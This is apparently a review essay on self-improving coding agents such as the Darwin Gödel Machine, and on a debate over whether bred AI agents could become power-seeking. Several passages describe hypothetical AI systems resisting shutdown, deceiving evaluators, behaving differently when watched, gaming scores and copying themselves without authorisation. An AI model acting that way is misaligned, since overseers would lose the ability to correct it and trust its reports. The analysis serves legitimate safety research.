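The agent in *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rewrites its own code in the computer's memory while it is running, instead of producing separate generations of agents. At each step a model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, can read the agent's current code, test it on validation questions, rewrite it, or start another round of improvement. It can also rewrite the code that decides how to make improvements, which stays fixed in Meta Agent Search. The resulting agent scored 64.2% on MGSM, against 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, but led by at most 1.5 points on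 three other benchmarks. Yin and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

The Gödel Agent overwrites its old version with each new one instead of keeping a population, so it has to detect any drop in its score and undo the damage itself. Of 100 trials on MGSM, 14% ended below the starting score, and another 4% stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it needed to continue modifying itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive protects it from both problems.

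When Yin and colleagues lifted the restrictions on which models the agent could use, its MGSM score rose to 90.6%, mainly because the agent began passing questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. This looks a little like resource-seeking, but the agent had been instructed to seek outside help, and it used that help for its task.

### Always building on the best version

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), which appeared a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes the most similar of these systems. Its starting agent was more elaborate than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with several sub-agents and an overseer, a model that checks on the work every 30 seconds and can cancel it. After each round of testing, the best agent so far reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement, and edits the code to make the next agent. Over 15 iterations,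 which cost about $7,000, the top score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

With 50 tasks, that figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and two consecutive versions scored 27% and 53%. Robeyns and colleagues limited each task to five minutes, which lowered the early scores, so part of the gain came from tools that edited files faster.

Robeyns and colleagues' system differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine mainly in that only its top agent reproduces. They found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first idea could worsen a whole run. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem in the greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which did worse than the full version.

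The other difference is in what counts as best. Robeyns and colleagues rank agents by a formula that includes the cost $c$ in dollars and the time $t$ in seconds for each problem, along with the benchmark score $p$:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

Suppose one agent solves half the problems and spends $2 and 150 seconds on each. It scores 0.25 for problems solved, 0.20 for cost and 0.125 for time, or 0.575 in total. Another solves 60% but spends $6 and just under 300 seconds on each, and scores about 0.40. The second agent scores lower despite solving more problems, so this rule selects against the overuse that STOP's scoring allowed. An agent that runs out of time also has its total for that problem halved.

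### Systems since late 2025

Later work has gone in two directions, one of which abandons the search. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) start every task with a scaffold of about 100 lines that can only run commands. They tell the agent that it may write its own tools, and remind it after each step to consider whether a new one would help. In one case, an agent fixing software that reads library catalogue records wrote a script to print the records in readable form. The method raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 74.2% to 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro, and from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Two other models gained 3.2 and 3.4 points. Because all four models improved, the gains are probably not just luck, though any one of them might be.

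The other direction is to keep the search and try to make each edit better informed. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases an edit on a single failed attempt, although its archive holds records of many agents on many tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) adds two kinds of edit that use more of this record. One compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, to distinguish recurring weaknesses from one-off failures. The other compares how agents from two lineages handled the same task. The failing agent studies what the other did and adapts the idea to its own scaffold, without copying the code, so a useful trait can pass between lineages.

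Liu and colleagues compared their Mendel Gödel Machine with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants have done. Both used the same open-weight model and the same number of tests and edits. On 60 Polyglot exercises, the Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine to 77.9%. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%, a difference of only three tasks. Removing either new kind of edit brought the Polyglot score below 80%. The effects on Polyglot are large, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expense limited the number of independent runs.

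*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, October 2026) adds forecasting to Hyperagents, in which one program contains both an agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that can edit the whole program, including itself. After the meta agent drafts a change, a separate forecasting program predicts how the changed agent would do on each task. If the predicted total is below the parent agent's actual score, the meta agent can revise the draft once. The system then tests the changed agent regardless of the forecast. Every few generations, the meta agent also edits the forecaster, and the new version replaces the old one only if it predicts later results better.

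Xie and colleagues measure progress by the best score found so far, averaged over 40 generations. On Polyglot the median was 0.306 with forecasting and 0.210 without it, a gain of 46%. Forecasting uses extra tokens, and the gain shrank to 10.9% when both versions had the same token budget, so much of the original gain came from using more tokens. On 166 tasks not used in the search, the selected agents beat the starting agent by 13.25 points with forecasting and by 5.42 points without it.

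### Whether the search earns its cost

Runs cost $7,000 or $22,000, which raises the question of whether the results justify the expense. The most direct challenge comes from *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, in which El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested searches of the kind Hu and colleagues introduced. They varied which agents they showed the meta agent before it wrote a new design. In one version, they showed it every earlier agent, as in the original. In another, they showed it only the seven hand-designed agents from the start, so it could not use its own discoveries. In a third, they showed it the seven best agents so far.

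| What the meta agent sees | Average score on held-out questions | Score on MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No search: best hand-designed agent | 49.0 | 38.4 |
| Every earlier agent | 52.2 | 41.2 |
| Only the seven hand-designed agents | 55.9 | 51.8 |
| The seven best agents so far | 55.2 | 53.5 |

The meta agent did worse when shown all of its earlier designs than when shown none of them. El and colleagues conclude that selecting the best designs improves the search. It helps slightly on the questions used during the search, but on held-out questions it does no better than ignoring earlier discoveries. This weakens the idea that such a search evolves anything, because if it does as well without inheritance, most of its gain comes from writing many designs and keeping the best. The finding is harder to extend to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose best agent carries six successive edits that build on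 one another.

El and colleagues also asked when a designed agent becomes cheaper per correct answer than a hand-designed one. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, $c$ the designed agent's cost per question, and $a$ its accuracy. Let $c_h$ and $a_h$ be the same quantities for the hand-designed agent. The designed agent becomes cheaper per correct answer after $n$ questions, where

$$n > \frac{C_0}{a\,c_h/a_h - c}$$

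provided the denominator is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that the hand-designed agent costs 1 cent a question and gets 60% right, and a $15 search finds one that costs 1.1 cents and gets 72% right. The denominator is 0.1 cents, so the search pays for itself after 15,000 questions. If the new agent cost 1.3 cents, the search would never pay.

In the experiments, the search broke even on only two of the four datasets, a reading test called DROP and a general-knowledge test called MMLU. Both took about 15,000 questions and used the version of the search that doesn't build on its earlier discoveries. El and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to other kinds of meta agent. Cost per correct answer is also a poor guide when someone badly needs a hard problem solved. A company with one serious bug won't care much that a cheaper agent solves more easy problems per dollar.

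Xia and colleagues make a similar complaint about coding agents. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, they report that Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0% without any search, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 53.3% after 1,231 hours of search. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the improved agent with the original on held-out tasks under matched conditions, to separate real improvement from the effects of extra attempts or computation. By that standard, the 2026 systems have better evidence than the earlier ones. Looking at the wider field, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that existing studies don't establish reliably accelerating improvement.

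The usual reply is that scaffolds still help as models improve. Live-SWE-agent's gains with four fairly strong models support this, but they came without a search, so they aren't evidence that evolving scaffolds helps. Liu and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They took a scaffold that had evolved with one model and ran it with another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose score on the 60 SWE-bench tasks rose from 45.0% to 75.0%. The gain is large, but the original model had scored 68.3% with the starting scaffold, so part of the gain probably came from replacing a scaffold that suited DeepSeek badly.

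Other results suggest that a better model often needs a different scaffold, or less of one. The agent that did best on ARC with GPT-3.5 had no advantage over a hand-designed agent when Hu and colleagues moved it to Claude Sonnet, the strongest model they tested. Another discovered design, with simpler feedback and more refinement, scored 48.3% with Sonnet, nine points above the best hand-designed agent. On hard maths and science questions, Robeyns and colleagues found that their whole agent system averaged 76%, while o3-mini, one of the models inside it, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly perfectly on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold, so a search could improve that result very little. Scaffolds can still help strong models, but outside a few benchmarks it remains doubtful that an expensive search is the best way to find them.

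### Which agents write their own successors

| System | What a new version inherits | Who writes the changes | What decides survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent's code | The parent, following a plan from o1 | Ability to edit code; then score and number of children set the chance of reproducing |
| Meta Agent Search | Ideas from any agent in the archive | A fixed meta agent | The meta agent's choice of what to reuse |
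| Self-Taught Optimizer | The previous improver's code | The previous improver | Average task score |
| Gödel Agent | Its own code, changed in place | The agent itself | The agent's decision to keep or undo a change |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The best agent's code | The best agent so far | Score, cost and speed |
| Live-SWE-agent | Nothing from earlier tasks | The agent, during a task | No selection between versions |
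| Mendel Gödel Machine | The parent's code, sometimes with ideas from another lineage | The parent | Test results of an agent and its descendants |
| Predictive self-evolution | The parent's task agent and meta agent | The parent's meta agent, sometimes after a forecast | A fixed selection rule taken from Hyperagents |

Meta Agent Search and Live-SWE-agent are the least relevant to whether evolution breeds a drive for power. The agents in Meta Agent Search answer questions and have no part in designing the next agent. Live-SWE-agent modifies its own tools, but it starts each task from the same scaffold, so behavior it develops in one task can't carry over to the next.

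The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) and the Gödel Agent are intermediate cases. Both write their own next versions, but each keeps only one version at a time. The Gödel Agent barely fits Lewontin's conditions, because it has no population in which some variants could leave more descendants than others. STOP selects among candidate rewrites, though its improver is a program for revising code that does much less than a coding agent.

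That leaves six systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Hyperagents, the Mendel Gödel Machine and predictive self-evolution. The last two build on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. In all six, agents that can run commands and edit files write their own successors and pass on their code. The number of descendants an agent leaves depends on how it and its offspring perform.

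## Whether agents bred to a benchmark are domesticated

In all six systems whose agents write their own successors, people chose the tests that determine which agents reproduce. Dog breeders also choose which animals reproduce, and most dogs are much friendlier than wolves. If the Darwin Gödel Machine works like a breeder, the fact that its agents evolve gives little reason to expect them to seek power. Boudry thinks it works this way, but three scientists who wrote about the system in 2026 think it is moving towards something more dangerous.

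### Evolution in degrees

Boudry and Friederich regard Lewontin's three conditions as a bare minimum. Wolves and competing products in a market both meet them. To describe how such populations differ, Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, which places each evolving population along several dimensions according to how closely it resembles the standard biological case. In that case, organisms copy their genes almost exactly, variation comes mostly from small undirected changes, and a small change usually makes a small difference to an organism's success. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

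The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles the standard case in some respects and not in others:

| Dimension | Standard biological case | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Almost exact, with occasional random errors | Exact, apart from deliberate edits |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | From a few lines to a new tool or workflow |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From one parent |
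| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | A plan from o1, which the parent carries out |
| What decides reproduction | Success in an environment | A formula that people wrote, based on test scores and number of children |

On inheritance, the system is closer to biology than the AI industry is. Companies borrow freely from one another, which tangles the lines of descent, and Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection loses its grip as this happens. Each Darwin Gödel Machine agent has a single parent, so its family tree really is a tree. (The Mendel Gödel Machine, whose agents adapt ideas from other lineages, is less tidy.)

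Boudry and Friederich care most about the last two rows. Intelligent agents can direct evolution by proposing variations or by selecting among them, and Boudry and Friederich think selection matters more. Even if every mutation is random, a breeder who decides which dogs reproduce also decides what the breed becomes.

Boudry and Friederich take their criterion from biology, where a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral. House cats are an awkward case, since many live with people but most choose their own mates. AI systems are much more clearly domesticated, because people decide which ones to build and release. GPT-5 was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed with other language models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich say evolutionary search in general is also domesticated, because people decide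 when to start, change or stop it.

Domestication matters because it can reverse what selection favours. In the wild, an instinct to stay alive and gather resources helps an animal leave offspring in nearly all circumstances, but under a breeder it may not. People have often killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result. Lewontin's conditions hold both in the wild and under a breeder, so we can't use them to predict which traits selection will favour.

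Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome of domestication depends on what the breeders want, and most people want AI that does as they ask. They don't claim that domestication always produces gentle creatures. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army that kept only its deadliest AI systems would also be domesticating them, so a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this to the Darwin Gödel Machine. He argues that people set the coding benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring. No agent reproduces on its own in the wild or has escaped the criteria that people imposed. He likens the system to a corn breeder and contrasts it with Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners.

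### How competition could take over from the breeder

Hendrycks wrote two years before the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared, but his argument challenges this use of the word "breeder". He agrees that people choose among AI systems but doubts that they have much freedom in choosing.

Suppose two companies sell agents that run advertising campaigns. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it will tend to make more money. Customers move to it, and the first company has to loosen its rule or lose business. This can happen even if nobody wants a law-breaking agent. Hendrycks concludes that what people select depends mostly on competition, and that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", so he doesn't use the distinction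 between natural and artificial selection in his main argument.

He explains self-preservation in a similar way. If one AI is easy to switch off and a company's daily operations have come to depend on another, the company is more likely to switch off the first. The second survives and later versions are based on it, even if neither system cares about surviving.

Hendrycks also thinks people are poor breeders of capable agents. Selecting against selfish behaviour works badly if an agent can tell when someone is watching and behave differently. It may also come too late, once people depend on a system. For example, it would be good to redesign the internet to be secure from the start, but no one can switch it off to do that. And a developer who breeds an unselfish agent can still lose the market to a competitor who didn't try to.

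The history of AI gives Hendrycks some support. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to deep learning, in which systems acquire their abilities from data. This made the systems more capable and versatile, but harder to understand. Hendrycks thinks developers accepted this because performance mattered more in their competition with each other.

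He argues that anyone who dismisses natural selection among AIs has to show that selection will be weak because AIs adapt slowly, differ little or face little competition. The claim that AIs adapt slowly is especially hard to defend, because a program can copy and alter itself in minutes, while human generations take decades.

### The step from breeding to an ecosystem

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reached a more cautious conclusion in *Evolvable AI*, published in Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people impose the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection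 arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich call the first domestication and the second going feral.

Müller and colleagues argue that some current techniques, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, though unlike Hendrycks they don't treat present-day AI development as natural selection already. In the passage that Boudry quotes, they stress that the machine's open-ended search improves its own coding capacities as well as its benchmark scores. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at writing its successor. Ordinary breeding has no equivalent, since breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at designing their offspring.

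They are also concerned about speed. Animals mostly have to wait for random mutations. According to an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which includes Szathmáry's institute, evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design. Boudry and Friederich see this directed variation as a reason to think AI evolution is less Darwinian. The two views are partly compatible. Deliberate edits make evolution faster, and whether the result is dangerous depends on what the edits aim at and which variants survive.

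Müller and colleagues also argue that AI's evolution could become dangerous before AI matches human intelligence. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without being clever, because the drugs kill the susceptible ones and leave the rest to multiply. An imperfect attempt to eliminate self-copying AI could likewise favour the copies best at evading it. Müller and colleagues therefore want people to keep complete, centralised control of AI reproduction.

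### How well the two readings fit the system

People control reproduction in the Darwin Gödel Machine only indirectly. They chose the tests, wrote the formula for selecting parents and can stop the run, but a weighted random draw picks the parents, and the system discards only agents that can't edit code. Boudry's claim that people determine which agents perform best and which ones the system discards is therefore not quite right.

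Müller and colleagues describe the benchmark tests as a check for "viable and interesting new functionality", but the selection formula doesn't measure how interesting an agent is. More importantly, the improvement in coding ability doesn't move the system towards an ecosystem scenario as they define it. The agents now produce some of the variation, but people still set the selection criteria. Even if an agent became superb at rewriting itself, people could still decide which copies to run and what to score them on.

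By the ordinary criterion, then, Boudry is right that people have domesticated these agents. Müller and colleagues have a better case if "edging closer" means that the agents are gaining skills they would need to reproduce without people. The agents do seem to be gaining such skills, but this concerns what could happen if control lapsed.

The dog analogy is also weak because dogs and agents are selected differently. Dogs became docile because breeders noticed aggression and acted on it. The formula that selects agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewards repairs to software such as Django, but has no term for docility, honesty or restraint. Boudry and Friederich say that everything depends on the breeders' desires, but an agent's chances of reproducing depend on its score, which captures only some of what the breeders want.

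Darwin's distinction between methodical and unconscious selection, which Boudry and Friederich mention in passing, is a better comparison. Breeders select methodically when they deliberately pursue a trait, and unconsciously when they just keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects methodically for test scores, and unconsciously for any trait that happens to accompany them. A drive for power need not be one of those traits, but nobody is breeding against it.

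### Whether breeding for intelligence weakens control

Müller and colleagues object that farm animals are a misleading precedent. Farmers select for traits such as milk or fur colour, which have little to do with whether they can control the animal. Developers will select AI for cognitive capacity. Humans control other species largely because humans are cleverer, so each successful generation of AI would reduce that advantage.

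Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for better play for decades, and the best programs now far outclass any human, yet they are no harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to be programmed or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't simply come with intelligence.

The chess example shows that a system can become vastly better at a task without acquiring unrelated goals. But it is a poor test of Müller and colleagues' objection, because a chess program only receives a position and returns a move. The comparison would be more convincing if Boudry could point to agents that can run commands and edit files and that stayed just as easy to control as they became much more capable.

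But Müller and colleagues also need another step, because an agent that is able to resist control may not be inclined to. If an agent has even a slight tendency to get in its operators' way, or is pursuing a badly specified task, greater ability could make the problem much harder to correct. Their objection is best read as a claim about how much damage an existing fault can do, and the example of chess computers doesn't answer that claim.

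It also applies only weakly to the Darwin Gödel Machine itself. Selection there improves only the scaffold, while the much larger gains on SWE-bench since then came from better models. If AI is closing the gap with human intelligence, breeding scaffolds isn't the main cause.

### Whether many selectors amount to a breeder

Critics of Boudry and Friederich also think the two exaggerate how centralised the control is. Anyone can copy and modify an agent template or a model with public weights, so users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. They add that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to attack computers.

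Boudry answers that this describes many breeders rather than none. Medieval crops and the older breeds of dog came from thousands of people making separate decisions, often without much thought and with no central programme. He suggests that differences in breeders' preferences should make it less likely that all AIs converge on a single selfish type, just as they produced many kinds of dog. He says the harm the criminals cause comes from human intentions, not from blind evolution.

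The point about diversity holds only where selectors' preferences differ. Sheepdogs and lapdogs look very different, but nearly everyone who bred dogs wanted animals that would live with people, and nearly all breeds can. If most buyers of AI agents also favour some trait that makes agents harder to switch off, such as being deeply built into a company's work, the buyers' other differences won't stop that trait from spreading. Hendrycks's examples are of this kind.

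Domestication can't rule out an acquisitive disposition, though it explains where one would come from. Boudry's answer about criminals largely concedes this practical point. Suppose a gang breeds agents that seize other people's computers and keeps the ones that seize the most. These agents would be domesticated, because the gang controls their reproduction, but after enough rounds they might well have an acquisitive disposition. Boudry and Friederich's own warning about military AI allows for this possibility.

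In a related dispute over market competition, Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. They argue that he uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AIs will evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They point to aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers wanted safety and regulators insisted on it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

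These examples refute the claim that competition always erodes safety, but Hendrycks's argument doesn't need a claim that strong. The examples also depend on customers and regulators being able to see failures, such as aircraft crashes. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque, but they see no reason why either problem should favour selfishness in particular. Taken alone, that seems right, but Hendrycks's case becomes stronger if selfish traits are both useful to the buyer and hard to detect, as with an agent that breaks the law only when it won't get caught.

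### Testing behaviour and missing rare failures

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2026. That July, Müller and colleagues argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can evaluate a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, or phenotype. Behavioural tests are bad at finding rare but catastrophic failures, and a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse.

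A benchmark can miss rare disasters. Suppose an agent does something disastrous on one task in 1,000. If the tasks are independent, it has about a 94% chance of completing 60 tasks without a disaster, and an 82% chance of completing 200. Most Darwin Gödel Machine agents attempt 60 or fewer. Even after 200 tasks without a disaster, an evaluator can only say with 95% confidence that the disaster rate is below about 1.5%. At a rate of one in 1,000, an operator who gave the agent a million tasks could expect about a thousand disasters. These figures also assume that the test would detect a disaster, but a coding benchmark may only check whether the code works.

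In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour while knowing nothing of genetics. He and Friederich had already compared opaque AI to traditional breeding, which occasionally produces nasty surprises, such as potatoes that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

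That history is only partly comforting. People bred useful animals without understanding them, but they watched each one for years, and one bad dog could do only limited harm. Users can run thousands of copies of a faulty agent on the day it is released.

Boudry could give a better reply for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though. Only the scaffold evolves, while the opaque foundation model stays fixed. A reviewer can read every edit to the scaffold, whereas dog breeders could not read the genetic changes they were selecting. This advantage shrinks as the number of agents grows, and reading the code won't reveal everything the model will do with a new tool. Still, Müller and colleagues' objection seems more serious for systems that also retrain the model.

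### Deception without a deceiver

A breeder can't remove a trait that the animals conceal. Müller and colleagues write that AI systems already show "deceptive competence", which they argue undermines the people who are supposed to judge which systems are safe. In their reply, they add that deception gives an AI leverage over humans whether it evolved or came from training.

Boudry and Friederich anticipated part of this. They agree that a selfish AI that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But such an AI is already selfish, so this doesn't explain how it became selfish. Natural selection could have made it selfish only if deceptive agents became a little more selfish in each of many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect that.

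This is a fair reply to the claim that evolution creates the selfishness, but it doesn't help much if the selfishness comes from elsewhere, such as the foundation model's training. Breeding would then have to remove the trait, which it couldn't do if the agents concealed it.

Boudry also doubts that current models deceive at all. He argues that they learned from human-written text, so in a story about a rogue AI they continue the story, much as they would declare their love in a romance. When a model appears deceptive, developers retrain it, so deception lowers its chances of influencing later versions. He cites Will Rinehart's observation that models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and calls this domestication at work. Domestication may explain the trend, but alignment tests, too, mostly examine behaviour, so scores would rise whether models had become more honest or just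 better at passing the tests.

Boudry's deeper argument rests on the biological meaning of deception, in which a deceiver gains something at another's expense. A moth with false eyes on its wings intends nothing, but genes for the pattern spread because it fools predators. He says that genes therefore have interests, in the sense that their future numbers depend on the outcome. A deployed language model has no such interest, because fooling a user doesn't help it propagate.

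This argument works for a chatbot but not for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent's score affects its chance of reproducing. A change to the scaffold that raised an agent's score by misleading the scoring system would leave more descendants, for the same reason that the moth's pattern does. The evolved code therefore has interests in exactly Boudry's sense. It doesn't follow that any agent wants to deceive, any more than the moth does, but Boudry can't dismiss deception in such systems on the ground that nothing is at stake.

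### Spreading and wanting

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "selfish". In the evolutionary sense, selfishness is behaviour that makes an agent or its information spread, often at the expense of others. The everyday sense is about motive, as when someone takes the last slice of cake because he wants it for himself.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that natural selection doesn't depend on genes, makes the evolutionary sense exact. Let $z$ be the amount of some trait that an agent has and $w$ its number of offspring. From one generation to the next, the average amount of the trait changes by

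$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Bars and $\mathrm{E}$ stand for averages over the parents, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference between a parent and its offspring. The first term measures selection and is positive when agents with more of the trait have more offspring. The second measures changes in the trait from parent to offspring, including deliberate edits.

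Suppose two of four agents run every test twice. The two with this habit have three children each, and the other two have one each. The covariance between having the habit and number of children is 0.5. Dividing that by the average of 2 children gives 0.25, so selection raises the habit's share from 50% to 75%, which matches the six of eight children that inherit it. If o1 then proposes edits that happen to remove the habit from two of those six, the second term is −0.25 and the share returns to 50%.

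The equation has no term for what an agent is trying to do. The habit of running tests twice spreads because agents that have it tend to have more children, and floppy ears would spread for the same reason. Boudry and Friederich say one could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as cleverly manipulating breeders with cuteness. They consider this description harmless but useless, because the breeders' preferences already explain the ears. Müller and colleagues view such descriptions more favorably, and ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger effect.

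Hendrycks says he uses "selfish" in the evolutionary sense. He counts an AI that takes over someone's job as behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. He also says that selfishness doesn't imply seeking power or even staying alive. A worker bee that dies defending its hive helps its relatives' genes spread, and elephants in places without predators have evolved to be smaller and weaker.

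So the evolutionary sense alone can't establish that agents are disposed to acquire resources or power. Hendrycks can still argue that evolving AI will harm people, since parasites do harm without any motive. But he also predicts that agents will purposefully manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom. To support that prediction, he needs to show that seeking power helps agents spread in the settings where they will actually compete, and it doesn't always help, as the elephants illustrate.

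Müller and colleagues' argument depends less on motives. They mainly fear AI that copies itself, varies and evades removal, and such AI would be about as hard to eradicate whether or not it wanted anything. Their claim about leverage over humans depends more on motives, because leverage matters mainly if the AI has some tendency to use it.

Boudry and Friederich deny that domesticated AI will want power, but they agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing blindly for survival and resources over many generations would probably come to strive for dominance. So they too need to explain how selection for spreading could lead to wanting. Blind selection isn't enough, since the RNA in Spiegelman's test tube went through it and wanted nothing. Their prediction is plausible because the AI systems they have in mind can already act in varied ways, which gives selection behaviour to work on. The Darwin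 Gödel Machine's agents can also act in varied ways, but they don't compete blindly.

Boudry needs further support for his claim that a desire for dominance must come from programming or from blind selection, which is a premise of the original argument for optimism. Domestication shows at most that blind selection isn't a source of that desire in domesticated agents. Defenders of instrumental convergence think there is a third source.

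### What the disagreement is really about

The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions and that blind evolution of AI agents would be dangerous. Boudry endorses Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He also thinks some will eventually get loose, though he expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses rather than the end of humanity.

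Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about what it means to control reproduction. They say that people control it if they make the choices. Hendrycks thinks people don't really have control if competition leaves them only one viable choice. By either definition, people controlled how the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents reproduced, because Zhang and colleagues could have added a safety test to the selection rule without going out of business. The disagreement would matter much more for a company that bred commercial agents this way and had to match its rivals' scores.

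Boudry's disagreement with Müller and colleagues is about timing and the burden of proof. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle covers the dangers of a technology but not the harm of going without it. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power that led to more deaths from air pollution. He is willing to consider a narrower rule for truly catastrophic risks, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely the catastrophe is.

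Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation in support of their estimate, but concede that this copying isn't yet a result of evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeding and an ecosystem will be hard to govern until someone makes it measurable.

Boudry's estimate depends partly on the number of generations. He thinks selfish drives would take thousands or even millions of generations of selection in the wild, and the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent on SWE-bench is six edits from its ancestor. This supports him if such drives have to build up through tiny changes. But he and Friederich also stress that AI evolves in leaps, because intelligent designers can make large changes at once. A single edit gave one lineage a working new editing tool, without a long series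 of half-finished versions. The small number of generations is therefore a weak safeguard. A stronger one is that every edit in these runs began as an attempt to write better code, though that doesn't rule out other ways of raising the score.

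## The view that power drives do not depend on evolution

The dispute over domestication is about how selection affects AI, but the best-known argument that AI will seek power, instrumental convergence, doesn't involve selection. Boudry remarked in Quillette that most people who imagine selfish, dominant AIs rely on this argument and pay surprisingly little attention to evolution. If instrumental convergence holds, the optimists' argument fails at its third step, which allows only two sources for a drive for power, natural selection and deliberate design.

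### The argument from usefulness

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot that cares only about playing chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it will try to stop them, and it will try to take resources because they would help it play. Omohundro says the same pressures apply whether such a system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, which breed solutions to problems.

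The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He partly agrees with the optimists. He says an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so we could expect it to care about things like food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island. His argument has roughly the following steps.

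1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. It can work out how its actions affect its chances of achieving that goal, and it acts accordingly.
3. For most such goals, its chances are better if it is still running later, still has the same goal, and has more resources.
4. So it has a reason to keep itself running, protect its goal and acquire resources, even if it places no value on these things in themselves.
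5. It will therefore tend to do them, unless they cost too much or conflict with something else it values.

None of the steps depends on how the agent came to exist. An agent that meets the first two conditions has the same reasons to seek power whether people wrote it by hand, trained it or bred it.

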